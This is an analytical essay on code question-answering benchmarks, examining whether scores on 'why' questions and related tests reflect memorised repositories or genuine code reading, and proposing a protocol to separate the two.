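Code-QA-Bench uses the four question types from SWE-QA: "what", "why", "where" and "how". Zhang and colleagues predicted that "why" questions would gain most from documentation, meaning that they would show the largest difference between the documented and code-only scores. The prediction seemed safe, since developers usually explain their reasons in comments and manuals. These are the mean scores of the four models on the code-derivable tasks, with 132 tasks of each type (differences may be off by 0.001 because of rounding):

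| Type | Closed-book | Code-only | Documented | Gain from documentation | Gap (code-only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.484 | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.003 | 0.376 |
| Why | 0.536 | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.003 | 0.301 |
| Where | 0.479 | 0.863 | 0.874 | 0.011 | 0.384 |
| How | 0.500 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.008 | 0.369 |

The prediction failed. "Why" questions gained 0.003 from documentation, which could easily be chance (p = 0.268). Only "where" questions gained significantly, by 0.011, or about a sixth of a point out of 15. "Why" questions did have the highest closed-book score of the four types, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that design rationale is "most susceptible to memorization".

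### The case for memorised rationale

The idea is plausible because people explain the reasons behind a famous project's design in manuals, tutorials and forum answers, so the same explanation may appear many times in a model's training data. By contrast, the order in which two obscure functions call each other may appear only in the code.

The mean closed-book score was 0.629 on the documentation-dependent tasks and 0.500 on the code-derivable ones. All four models did better on the documentation-dependent tasks, by 0.115 to 0.154. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher mean partly to remembered design rationale.

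"Why" questions have a fairly small lead of 0.036 to 0.057, or between half a point and one point out of 15. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether it is statistically significant, but their confidence intervals for whole models suggest that the lead over "where" questions is probably real and the lead over "how" questions is borderline at worst.

However, memory alone doesn't explain the pattern. A model that remembers an answer can normally give it with or without tools, so better recall should raise both scores, but "why" questions have the lowest code-only score of the four types. Their gap is 0.075 smaller than the average for the other types, and about a third of that difference comes from the lower code-only score.

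Access to the code closed 65% of the gap between the closed-book score and a perfect score, (T − C)/(1 − C), for "why" questions and 73% to 74% for the other types. Recall cancels out of this share in the simple algebra, so the share should be about the same for all four types if "why" questions differed only in how much the models recalled. So either models can guess reasons more easily than other facts, or they have more trouble finding them in code. Graded scores fit the algebra only roughly, but we would expect a lower share for "why" questions if reasons were easy to guess.

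Models could get the same closed-book scores while recalling quite different shares of the answers. If they correctly guess 30% of the answers they don't recall, whatever the type of question, then they recall 34% of the answers to "why" questions and 27% of the others. But if they recall 27% for every type, they would get the same score on "why" questions by correctly guessing 37% of the answers they don't recall.

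### What the "why" questions actually ask

The "why" type combines questions about design rationale, the purpose of a function or module, and performance. Zhang and colleagues spread the questions evenly across these subtypes, so only about 44 of the 132 concern design rationale, and these have no separate score. They could have averaged 0.61 from memory if the other two subtypes averaged 0.50, or 0.49, which is below the score for "how" questions, if the other two averaged 0.56. The only "why" question printed with its reference answer, the one about `ogrinspect`, is labelled "purpose exploration".

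The audit of the reference answers is a bigger problem, because the auditor's instructions list "design rationale from docstrings" among the claims to delete. A reason that Django's developers gave only in a docstring should therefore be missing from the reference answer, and a model would earn nothing for remembering it. A model can earn closed-book credit for remembering the developers' reasons only where the code reveals the same reasons.

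The audit also explains why the prediction about documentation failed, and Zhang and colleagues call the negligible gain consistent with their design. A fairer test would use the documentation-dependent tasks, whose answers were not audited, but the researchers publish no scores by question type for those tasks.

The surviving reasons can often be guessed. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to "why" questions, it was instructed to look for "defensive checks, performance optimizations, fallback logic". An engineer who has never seen the project can guess that a check guards against bad input, that a cache saves time, and that a fallback keeps the program running when something is missing. A model can do the same, especially if the question mentions the check or the cache.

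The reasons in the reference answers are Claude's interpretation of the code. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) describes a language model's interpretation of code as an approximation of the developer's intent that is not guaranteed to match it. For example, the same lines may be correct if the developer meant to forbid overlapping memory buffers and faulty if the developer meant to allow them. A second model that has not seen the code may well infer the same intent as Claude when asked why the code is as it is. It would then get a good closed-book score for agreeing with Claude, whether or not the developers had that reason.

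The comparison of 0.629 with 0.500 is also weak because Zhang and colleagues built the two sets of tasks differently. The answers to the code-derivable tasks had to go beyond the documentation, whereas a model wrote each answer to the documentation-dependent tasks in a single turn from the documentation alone. The first set therefore covers deliberately obscure details, while the second covers things that developers thought worth explaining to users. The second set would probably be easier to answer from memory even if it contained no design rationale. It is unclear how much rationale it contains, since documentation also covers usage, deprecation warnings and special cases.

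All ten repositories are well known, so there is no unfamiliar project for comparison. If models also scored highest on "why" questions about a private project, memory of the project could not explain those scores.

### Benchmarks that score design rationale separately

SWE-QA-Pro reports scores for design rationale separately, but only for runs with tools. Its 65 "why" questions include 24 on design rationale, 33 on performance and 8 on purpose. The five proprietary models averaged 38.46 out of 50 on design rationale, 35.39 on performance and 37.48 on purpose, or 36.78 on all "why" questions together. Performance questions are the main reason for the low "why" average. The design rationale score was slightly above the same models' average of 38.07 over the whole benchmark, which doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' description of causal questions as especially challenging when they involve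 design rationale. Design rationale had the highest average score of the twelve subtypes across six other models, including the two versions that Lyu and colleagues trained, although most of the six did better on some other subtype.

With only 24 questions, these averages are imprecise. But they show that a score for "why" questions, which Zhang and colleagues use as a proxy for design rationale, can be a poor guide to it.

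SWE-QA-Pro doesn't publish closed-book scores by question type, so it can't show whether models remember design rationale better than other material. Even those scores might not settle this, because the benchmark had already filtered out questions that three models answered well from memory. If those models remembered rationale best, the filter would have removed much of the evidence.

Design rationale had the highest tool-access score of the twelve subtypes on the 720-question version of SWE-QA, averaging 71.48 out of 100 over six models. It also came first, at 70.13, when *DeepRepoQA* (2026) ran a different agent on the same questions with four models and three judges. Peng and colleagues suggest that models do well when docstrings, comments or architectural notes state the answer in plain language. This is consistent with "why" questions ranking lower on Code-QA-Bench, where the auditor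 removed reasons that depended on such text.

The questions may also be easy. SWE-QA's printed example of a design-rationale question is why a method "defer[s] frame node visitation until the local variable type attribute is accessed" instead of visiting the frames upfront. Few programmers will know the project, but most could answer that the delay avoids work that may be unnecessary. Neither SWE-QA nor *DeepRepoQA* gives closed-book scores by subtype, so it's unclear how much of the high score comes from reading the explanation rather than guessing it.

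### Generic reasons, recorded reasons and mechanisms

A good answer to a "why" question can contain very different kinds of information. A generic reason is one that ordinary software practice suggests. A recorded reason is one that the developers wrote down. A mechanism is what the code does, from which a reader may infer what the design is good for. The three can overlap, but they call for different tests:

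| | Lazy evaluation in Django's ORM | The split of `ogrinspect` | What can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reason | It avoids unnecessary queries | It lets other code reuse the output before it becomes one string | No condition can separate it from memory |
| Recorded reason | What the developers wrote about choosing lazy evaluation | What the developers wrote about making the split | The documented condition against the code-only one, if the supplied files contain the reason |
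| Mechanism | Filtering builds up a query, and using the results runs it | The command-line tool collects the lines and adds its own | The code-only condition against the closed-book one |

Zhang and colleagues use the question about lazy evaluation only as an illustration and print no reference answer for it. A model that answers from memory that lazy evaluation prevents unnecessary queries gives only the generic reason. An agent with access to the code can add that filtering a queryset returns a new queryset and that looping over the new queryset triggers the query. A model that named the internal method responsible without seeing the code would show some memory of Django's code, but not of why its developers chose the design.

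It would be harder to show that a model remembers the recorded reason. The manual describes when a query runs, and the old ticket in Django's issue tracker is about how to explain this to newcomers. Neither necessarily records why the developers chose lazy evaluation. If they did write down a reason, it was quite likely efficiency. In that case, a model that guessed the reason would give the same answer as one that remembered it, and no combination of closed-book and tool-access scores could distinguish the two.

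The full `ogrinspect` question also asks how Django's command-line tool uses the split. The three required points that Zhang and colleagues print all describe mechanisms. The first is that the private function produces the lines one at a time and the public one joins them. The question's wording reveals part of this by calling the private function a generator. The other two are that the command-line tool uses the private function to append its own lines and to work out which options to pass on.

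The code-only condition is a good test of whether an agent can find these facts, but the facts don't establish why the developers made the split. The reference answer's claim that the separation "serves two purposes" is an inference from how the tool uses the function. The developers may have had those purposes in mind, or they may have split the function to make it easier to test and only later found another use for the generator. If a commit message gave that other reason, a model that had memorised the message would get no credit for giving it.

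A closed-book answer that described how the tool inspects the parameters would be fairly strong evidence that the model had memorised this part of Django's code. But the benchmark would still count the answer as a good response to a "why" question.

### Where developers record their reasons

Many recorded reasons are outside the files an agent receives. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, traced the reasons for 63 commits (recorded changes to a project's code) in five popular Java projects. They gathered the commit messages, the comments in the changed code, and the related issues, code reviews and pull requests (proposals to merge a change, usually with a discussion attached). Two annotators labelled each sentence that stated the goal of the change, the need for it or an alternative the developers considered.

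Almost every commit had a stated goal, such as removing a feature. Only 34 of the 63 had a stated need, meaning a reason why the change was necessary or why the developers made it in a particular way. The 86 sentences that gave such reasons were distributed as follows:

| Place | Share of sentences stating a need |
|---|---|
| Issues | 45.4% |
| Pull requests | 32.6% |
| Commit messages | 16.3% |
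| Comments in the code, including Javadocs | about 6% |

Design rationale is about why developers chose one design over another, so it matters where the rejected alternatives were recorded. They never appeared in the code files or even in commit messages, only in issues, pull requests and code reviews.

The proportions may differ for Django. Sun and colleagues studied individual changes to Java projects and did not include manuals, where developers may explain larger decisions. They also left out mailing lists and chats, which were not consistently available and may contain some of the missing reasons. Still, a copy of a repository's files is unlikely to contain most of what its developers wrote about their decisions.

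The agents in Code-QA-Bench have limited access to each project's history and documentation. The code-only copy has no commit history because Zhang and colleagues delete the folder containing it. Even in the documented condition, the agents have no access to the issue tracker and no tool for querying the commit history, which Git stores in compressed form. Their search tool covers only Python files, so it can find docstrings and comments but not the text of the manuals. To use Django's 724 documentation files, an agent has to browse the folders and choose which files to open. This may have reduced the gains from documentation.

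When the reason for a design choice is outside the supplied files, tools help little, so the gap between the closed-book and tool-access scores shrinks whether or not the model remembers the reason. Suppose a benchmark asks only for reasons recorded in an issue tracker that its agents can't open. One model recalls 60% of them and another recalls 10%, and both guess a fifth of the rest correctly. With or without tools, the first model scores 68% and the second scores 28%, so both gaps are zero. Treating a small gap as a sign of memorisation would lead to the same conclusion about both models, even though one remembers six times as many reasons as the other.

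This example assumes that the reference answers contain the reasons from the tracker. Code-QA-Bench's reference answers contain those reasons only when the code also reveals them, so its scores would not reflect the first model's better memory.

Language models can find recorded reasons when given access to them. Sun and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the issues, pull requests and other material connected with 50 of the commits. The model found 93.2% of the sentences that stated a goal, a need or an alternative, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked stated one. A benchmark could therefore add a condition that supplies this material, which would make the comparison between remembering a reason and looking it up fairer.

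### When several reasons are defensible

A recorded reason for a design decision may not be the only good answer, or the one that guided the developers at the time. David Parnas and Paul Clements (1986) argued in *A Rational Design Process* that real software design is never fully rational, because designers learn things late, make mistakes and change their minds. They still recommended writing the documentation as if the process had been rational, much as mathematicians publish a polished proof rather than the route they took to find it. Such documentation is useful to later developers, but the reasons it gives may have been worked out after the decision.

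Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) implies a different limit. Naur held that programmers' real knowledge of a program is a theory of how it relates to the world and why each part is as it is, and that documentation can't fully express this theory. If he was right, a reference answer taken from documents captures only part of what the developers would say if asked.

*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared reasons written by language models with those written by people. The study used 100 decisions from Stack Overflow and GitHub, all posted after the training cutoffs of the five models tested. Each model received a description of the problem and the decision, and had to explain the decision. With a simple prompt, the models gave 62.7% of the experts' reasons on average. GPT-4 gave the highest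 share, 69.7%.

The models can't have memorised these discussions, so models can evidently infer a large share of experts' reasons. The task was easier than a closed-book question about Django, because the prompt described the problem the decision was meant to solve. The models may also have known some of the software involved. But they were small or old by current standards, with training cutoffs between 2021 and 2023, and newer models would probably infer more.

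The models gave about 4.5 reasons per decision, and the experts about two. Only 27.8% of the models' reasons matched an expert's. Zhou and colleagues judged another 64% correct and helpful, though no expert had mentioned them, and only 3% misleading. So decisions usually had several good reasons, and the experts had written down only some of them.

A design choice can have several sound reasons, which complicates scoring against a single reference answer. A model that gives one sound reason may get a low mark because the developers mentioned a different one. A model that lists five reasons is more likely to cover the required points, and a judge may not penalise the extras if they are true. A model may therefore get a higher closed-book score by listing many sensible possibilities than by correctly remembering the reason that mattered.

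Generic reasons can also be wrong. One decision in the set was to run two parts of a program in separate processes because they needed different versions of Microsoft's .NET framework. GPT-3.5's explanation was that this would use system resources more efficiently, but passing data between the processes made the program slower.

Even with access to the code, a model can wrongly attribute a program's behaviour to a design decision. One SWE-QA-Pro question asks why the compiler for Hy, a programming language that runs on top of Python, creates redundant variables when it translates nested conditions. Claude Code explored the repository and attributed the redundancy to a fundamental architectural decision to put correct behaviour ahead of performance. The human annotators found that the compiler already had an optimisation for reusing such variables, but one of Hy's own constructs expanded into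 a form that bypassed it. Lyu and colleagues wrote that Claude Code's answer "superficially blamed design philosophy". The redundancy may have been only an oversight, although the question presupposed a design choice.

Human reviewers caught this error and corrected the reference answer, but Code-QA-Bench has no such review. If a similar error passed its automatic checks, a model that guessed the same wrong design philosophy from memory could score well.

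### What a sound question would need

A question that tests memory of design rationale should ask about a decision whose recorded reason general practice would not suggest. A change studied by Sun and colleagues is a possible example. The developers of OkHttp, a library that Java and Android programs use to make web requests, removed support for ALPN, which lets a program and a server agree on a communication protocol. In the commit message, they said only that they were dropping it. Someone who didn't know the project might guess that few people used the feature, that it was hard to maintain or that something better had replaced it. The reason recorded in the related issues is that an ALPN function on Android was not safe to call from several threads at once and could crash the program. A comment in the changed file also mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4.

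In a benchmark, it is better to ask what reason OkHttp's developers gave for removing ALPN support than to ask why they removed it, because the stated reason is on record. Graders also don't have to decide whether that reason was the real one, or whether another would have been just as good.

Before using the question, the benchmark's makers should check that people can't guess the answer. They could describe the change to experienced programmers who don't know OkHttp and ask for as many likely reasons as possible. If several suggested a threading bug on Android, the question would be a poor test of memory. The makers could run the same check at a larger scale with language models, if the description hid the project's identity well enough.

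The makers should also check where the reason is recorded. The documented condition can test a question about the concurrency bug because the comment is in the file, and the code-only condition removes that comment. The alternatives the developers discussed are recorded only in an issue, so a question about them would need a condition that lets the agent read the issue tracker. Otherwise, a low tool-access score would only show that the answer was missing.

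The judge should score the three kinds of information separately. For OkHttp, that could mean one mark for the recorded reason, another for correctly describing the code the developers removed, and none for general remarks about maintenance. Other true reasons should neither earn nor lose points. If a model named the Android bug from memory, that would be good evidence that it had learned the project's history. If it named the bug only after reading the comment, the difference between the documented and code-only scores would measure the documentation's contribution, as intended.

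Such questions would be harder to find than those in the current benchmarks. Nearly half of the commits that Sun and colleagues examined had no stated need, and many stated reasons are probably as predictable as the case for lazy evaluation. Questions about unusual reasons would also be unrepresentative of what developers ask, so the scores would measure memory better than they measured a model's usefulness for everyday "why" questions.

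## Further tests that narrow the explanation

Repeating the comparison on newer questions, a less familiar project or a disguised copy of the same project can rule out explanations that one pair of scores cannot.

### Before and after the training cutoff

If a model learned the answers in training, it should do worse from memory on questions too recent to be in its training data. Alebachew and colleagues checked this by splitting StackRepoQA's Stack Overflow questions at 20 April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at 1 June 2024 for GPT-4o. The models, the website and the scoring method stayed the same. The scores, out of 10, were:

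| Model and condition | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 6.97 | 5.97 | −1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed-book | 6.59 | 5.44 | −1.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tool-access | 7.00 | 5.68 | −1.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gap | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.17 |

Both closed-book falls are statistically significant, and Alebachew and colleagues attribute them to memorised question-answer pairs. The GPT-4o date must be wrong, because they tested a May 2024 version, which can't have trained on data from the end of that month. Some of the "before" questions were therefore new to the model. If memorisation caused the fall, this error makes the fall look smaller than it was.

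The change in the gap is harder to explain, because the gap equals (1 − m)(t − g) in the simple algebra and so should grow when the model recalls less. Suppose a model recalls 40% of the answers to old questions and none of the answers to new ones, and gets 30% of the rest right without tools and 80% with them. Its closed-book score falls from 0.58 to 0.30, but its tool-access score falls only from 0.88 to 0.80, because it can use tools to answer most of the questions it can't answer from memory. The gap therefore grows from 0.30 to 0.50. Claude's gap shrank instead, because its tool-access score fell more than its closed-book score.

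Harder questions could produce this result. If tools gave the right answer to only 55% of the later questions, the gap in the example would shrink to 0.25. Alebachew and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask language models questions they would once have posted on Stack Overflow, so the ones they still post may well be harder. Claude may also have used memory alongside its tools. A model that remembers a similar discussion can search for the right class directly, and it loses this help on questions from after the cutoff. Chance could also explain the result, since the two gaps differ by only 0.17 points and the choice of judge alone moved Claude's closed-book score by 1.33.

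The projects in StackRepoQA are 11.6 years old on average, so a model may know the code quite well even when the question is from 2025. The fall in closed-book scores is therefore better evidence that models memorised Stack Overflow answers than that they memorised repositories.

A sudden drop in scores can help distinguish memorisation from a gradual rise in difficulty. *InteractBench* (2026), a set of competitive programming problems, calculates each model's average score on all problems from a given year onwards, then moves the starting year forward. A sharp fall would suggest that the model had memorised problems from a particular period. None of the six model configurations showed one, but these running averages can hide a sharp fall. For example, if a model solves 80% of the problems from each of four years and 40% from each of the next two, with equally many problems per year, the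 average slides from 67% to 53% and then drops to 40%. The largest single drop is then only 13 points, whereas separate scores for each year would show the full 40-point fall.

The style of the questions also affects whether scores drop after a model's cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers spread over 26 months. Eight models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs, and on average did 2.19 percentage points better. The researchers then blanked out terms in the abstracts of papers from the same collection and asked three of the models to fill them in. All three did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff.

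A model can have read the source material without its scores dropping after the training cutoff. Remembering the wording of an abstract helps a model fill in a blank, but it helps less with a question of five or more steps, which depends mostly on working out the answer. Models might therefore have memorised the repositories in Code-QA-Bench and SWE-QA-Pro, whose questions also come from language models, even if a date test on those benchmarks showed no drop.

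### Questions about new facts

*LiveBrowseComp* makes the subject matter itself new. Its 335 human-written questions depend on facts published within 90 days of the benchmark's construction. The facts come from public records of films, video games, sports matches, earthquakes, software vulnerabilities and news events. The benchmark excludes events that had received wide attention, and checkers discarded any question they could answer from older evidence.

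All eleven models scored below 2% from memory, whereas the best closed-book score on BrowseComp was 44.5%. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The agent software and search tools were the same for both benchmarks.

*LiveBrowseComp* also tested whether its new questions were simply harder to research than BrowseComp's. People who had not written any of the questions used web search to answer some from each benchmark, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, and took about as long on each. People get no help from what a language model has memorised, so they should also have done worse on the new questions if those answers were harder to find.

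The match makes it much more likely that the models' scores fell because they could no longer rely on memory. It doesn't rule out difficulties that affect only models, such as an interactive page that a person can operate but a model's page reader can't.

The new questions also make it possible to estimate t, the chance of finding an answer that the model doesn't recall. Since the models recalled almost nothing, t is close to their tool-access score. The next step is to assume that each model recalled as much of BrowseComp as its closed-book score allows, and to predict its BrowseComp score with search:

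MiniMax M2.5: 0.445 + 0.555 × 0.280 = 0.60

DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 0.204 + 0.796 × 0.383 = 0.51

MiniMax actually scored 60.4%, so recalled answers could account for its whole advantage on the older benchmark. DeepSeek scored 61.4%, about ten points more than predicted. Memory may have guided DeepSeek's searches even when it didn't supply the answer, or the new questions may have been harder for DeepSeek in some unnoticed way. DeepSeek may also have recalled more than its closed-book score indicates, though it would have had to recall 37% of the answers to explain the gap. The calculation is rough because the closed-book scores count the best of four attempts, while the search scores are averages.

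With code, researchers can also invent the subject matter. Mohammadi and colleagues made up four software libraries and asked models to convert programs from version 1 of each library to version 2, a task with 12 requirements. In 154 trials without the rules or the files, the models met none of the requirements. With both in the prompt, they met at least nine in 299 of 300 trials.

A fifth invented library had a design that is common in the programming languages Rust and Elm. In closed-book tests, models from five families most often met three of its 12 requirements. Because the library didn't exist, they must have inferred these by analogy, so a closed-book score of 25% is possible without any memorisation of the project.

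### Unfamiliar repositories

Most benchmark makers want to ask about real projects, so they need another way to estimate how much a model can infer. The file-naming test in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* gives a rough estimate. Given only a bug report, models named the right file in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and up to 53% of tasks from other projects, though the paper's chart seems to show up to 56% for those projects.

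The 53% probably overestimates the guessing rate, because the outside projects include NumPy, pandas, SciPy and PyTorch, which are among the best-known Python software. They were chosen because models had probably trained on them. Some of the 53% therefore comes from memory, so the 23-point difference understates how much the models remembered about the SWE-bench projects.

The outside bugs may also have been harder to locate for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, fewer of their reports may mention a file. The paper addresses this by leaving out reports that contain file paths or import statements. OpenAI's o3 then scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% outside it, again a difference of 23 points. Such clues evidently help on both sets, but they don't explain the difference in scores.

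The choice of outside projects affects the estimated share of recalled answers. The paper also tested 75 tasks from projects in C#, another programming language. The bug reports were slightly longer than SWE-bench's and the projects had about as many files, yet no model named the right file more than 36% of the time. A guessing rate of 36% gives an estimated share of about 0.63 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.49 for a rate of 53%. However, file names may be harder to predict in C#. A good baseline would come from projects in the same language as SWE-bench's, with a similar size and layout, that few people have written about.

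### Evidence of direct recall

All of these comparisons infer memorisation from a difference between average scores. A more direct test checks whether a model can produce something it could hardly have worked out.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* removed the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the bug report and the rest of the file. It then measured the share of the model's five-token sequences that also appeared in the official version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on outside projects. The drop from 34.9% to 18.2% is the most informative result because the projects are the same and only the issues differ. General knowledge of these projects should have produced nearly as much overlap on the newer issues, so Claude probably remembered particular fixes.

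In another test, models saw only the lines of code just before a fix and had to continue them. They reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Some of those sections may be short and predictable, and the paper gives no figure for unfamiliar code, so it's unclear how many matches come from memory.

OpenAI's investigation, published in February 2026, shows how to judge whether a model has memorised a single task. GPT-5.2 received a Django task's identifier and a fragment of its description, which said that a login function should not query the database when the username is `None`. The model named the file and the function and gave the exact condition added in the official fix. A programmer could guess from the fragment that the condition checks for a missing username, but it also checks for a missing password, which the fragment doesn't mention.

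Faulty tasks can reveal memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of the faulty tasks OpenAI describes, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A correct solution that used any other name would fail. OpenAI accepts that a model might come up with the name by itself, so one such success is weak evidence of memorisation, but a long series would be hard to explain by luck.

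Chen and colleagues measured recall more systematically. Human experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified task to the models piece by piece, from general to specific. After each round, the experts either revealed more or stopped and asked for more concrete details. They graded each result on four levels: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or of names in the code, recall of the logic of the fix, and recall of the fix itself or of details from the tests. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% reached the top grade.

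Unlike the gap between closed-book and tool-access scores, graded probing identifies which tasks a model remembers and what details it remembers about them, and the result doesn't depend on how well the model uses tools. Two models with the same gap could have very different grades. Probing can also detect memory of a task that the model would have solved anyway.

This evidence would be more convincing with a control, but Chen and colleagues don't report probing the models on issues too recent to be in the training data. Without that control, it's unclear how often the experts would mistake a good guess for recall, especially in the two middle grades.

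Finding no copied text does not rule out memorisation. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), agents wrote tests for existing projects, and their successful tests typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the official ones. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but an agent could still remember what the official tests check and write its own version.

Developers now use signs of memorisation to filter benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation and no model reproduced a complete fix. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened both benchmarks for memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and excluded the suspect problems from its headline scores.

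### Altered repositories

Another test is to keep the task but disguise the repository. In Chen and colleagues' version, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The code still contains everything an agent needs, but an agent that remembers Django can no longer search for the names it knows. On one Django bug, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same fix both times.

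Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the largest loss in the study, 14.4 percentage points, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. The other three models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points on all 500 tasks.

The main rival explanation is that the new names are less descriptive, since a newcomer can infer something about database queries from `QuerySet` but nothing from `LedgerSuite`. To test this, Chen and colleagues applied the same disguise to 110 tasks that arose after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise.

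That is only 19 tasks. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified with the disguise, and the same proportion here would be four or five tasks, a drop that could go unnoticed amid random variation. The number of actions is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8.15% on the newer tasks. If bad names were the whole problem, we would expect similar increases.

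The effect on questions about code is less consistent. On 144 SWE-QA questions, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 4.64 points out of 100 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by only 0.55. DeepSeek took 43% more actions, so it may have replaced what it remembered with extra searching.

Not every alteration is a test of memory. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REPOMIRAGE*, also changed the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do. They made three kinds of change:

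- They replaced direct imports with chains that pass through four extra files.
- They renamed the file that needed fixing and put similar-looking fake files near it.
- They moved fixed values out of the code and into separate data files.

Across eight models, the average share of solved tasks fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files an agent opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

This fall of 17 points does not measure the contribution of memory, because even a developer who had never seen the project would need longer to follow an import through four extra files or to tell the real file from the fakes. Li, Zhang and colleagues designed the changes to demand more reasoning across files, and they present the result as a weakness in that reasoning. Memory may still have contributed, since a model that has memorised where Django keeps its code loses that advantage when the file moves.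 Separating the two effects would require making the same changes to projects absent from the models' training data, but all of the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the added structure causes much of the difficulty. The researchers turned their changes into new tasks, such as restoring a missing link in a chain of imports. GPT-5 restored 11.1% of the missing links unaided and 81.9% when the researchers explained how they had altered the repository. The explanation described the alterations, not the original project, so it wouldn't have helped GPT-5 recall Django.

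*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) shows that even small changes can have this side effect. Its 14 types of change include swapping the two branches of a condition, which should make the code barely harder to read. But others add code that never runs and contains a word the agent is likely to search for, which gives the agent a false match whether or not it remembers the project. The benchmark also counts a change as harmless if the project's tests give the same results, so it could miss a difference that the tests don't cover.

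Changing what the code does would reveal how far an agent relies on memory when it has tools. Suppose a benchmark maker changes an arbitrary default value in pytest from 50 to 70 and updates the tests and documentation to match. An agent that reads the file will report 70, while one that reports 50 has relied on its memory, because neither the repository nor common practice would suggest that number. The changed detail has to be arbitrary. If the benchmark maker reversed the order of pytest's clean-up steps, an agent might give the old order because last-in, first-out is the usual convention.

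### Adding examples instead of tools

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) also compares a model with and without added context, but the context is other texts from the same dataset. Its method, CoDeC, measures the probability a model assigns to the words of a text, first alone and then with another text from the dataset in front. The added text usually helps the model predict the first text if the dataset is new to it, but adds little and can disrupt recall if the model has memorised the dataset. The score is the share of texts for which the added text makes the model less confident.

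The researchers tested CoDeC on models whose training data is public. When they compared a dataset from the training data with one from outside it, CoDeC gave the training dataset the higher score in 99.9% of cases. The best of three older methods did so in 89.6%. CoDeC uses no judge or agent, so differences in writing style or skill with tools can't affect its scores.

The method also requires access to the model's word probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models, and it scores a whole dataset, not single questions. Training on related data can also raise the score. After Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the score was high even for MMLU questions the model had not seen. They therefore warn that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. For the same reason, the method can't separate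 question contamination from subject-matter memorisation.

### A combined protocol

Someone who wants to know how much of a model's score on Django comes from memory could combine the most useful of these tests as follows:

1. Write about 100 questions on Django and another 100, by the same method, on a project that the model can't have seen. This could be a private codebase, or one that its developers started after the training cutoff. It should also be a Python project of similar size and layout.
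2. Have programmers who know neither project answer a sample from both sets with search tools. If they do much worse on one set, replace some of its questions.
3. Run the closed-book and tool-access conditions on both sets at least three times. Use the same instructions about guessing in both conditions, and report marks for correct facts separately from marks for style.
4. Use the closed-book score on the unseen project as the guessing rate g, and calculate m for Django.
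5. Probe the model for direct recall on the Django questions it answered best from memory. Probe it in the same way on questions about the unseen project, to see how often a guess passes for recall.
6. Disguise the names in both projects and repeat the tool-access runs. Only a loss that is larger on Django than on the unseen project is evidence of memory.

For example, suppose the model scores 0.55 from memory and 0.85 with tools on Django, and 0.30 from memory and 0.75 with tools on the unseen project. Then m = (0.55 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.36. If recalled answers were its only advantage on Django, it should score 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.75, or 0.84, with tools. The actual score of 0.85 is close to this, so there is little sign that memory also guided its searches. If the actual score were 0.95, memory would probably be helping the model search as well, or the Django questions would be easier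 to answer with tools.

Closed-book runs need careful isolation. Mohammadi and colleagues had to discard runs from four earlier versions of their set-up because the models could read answer keys, other trials or the scripts that generated the tasks. They also had to hide the test names because the names gave away some of the rules.

For one model, the protocol takes 1,200 runs for the two basic conditions and 600 more for the disguised projects. The closed-book half of the basic runs takes little compute, but agent runs take much more, especially in disguised repositories. In the study by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash read about 1.0 million tokens per task in the original repositories and 3.7 million in the disguised ones. Running 500 disguised tasks three times each would therefore take about 5.6 billion tokens. Probing also adds compute, since OpenAI's method allows 15 turns per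 task, or up to 7,500 per model on SWE-bench Verified.

Human work may be the largest expense. *LiveBrowseComp* had three people try to solve each question and dropped any question that at least one of them solved within 30 minutes. If all three used the full half hour, this check alone took about 500 hours for the 335 questions that remained. New questions also go out of date. Once a model has trained on the project in the second set, that project no longer provides a guessing rate, and someone has to find another one.

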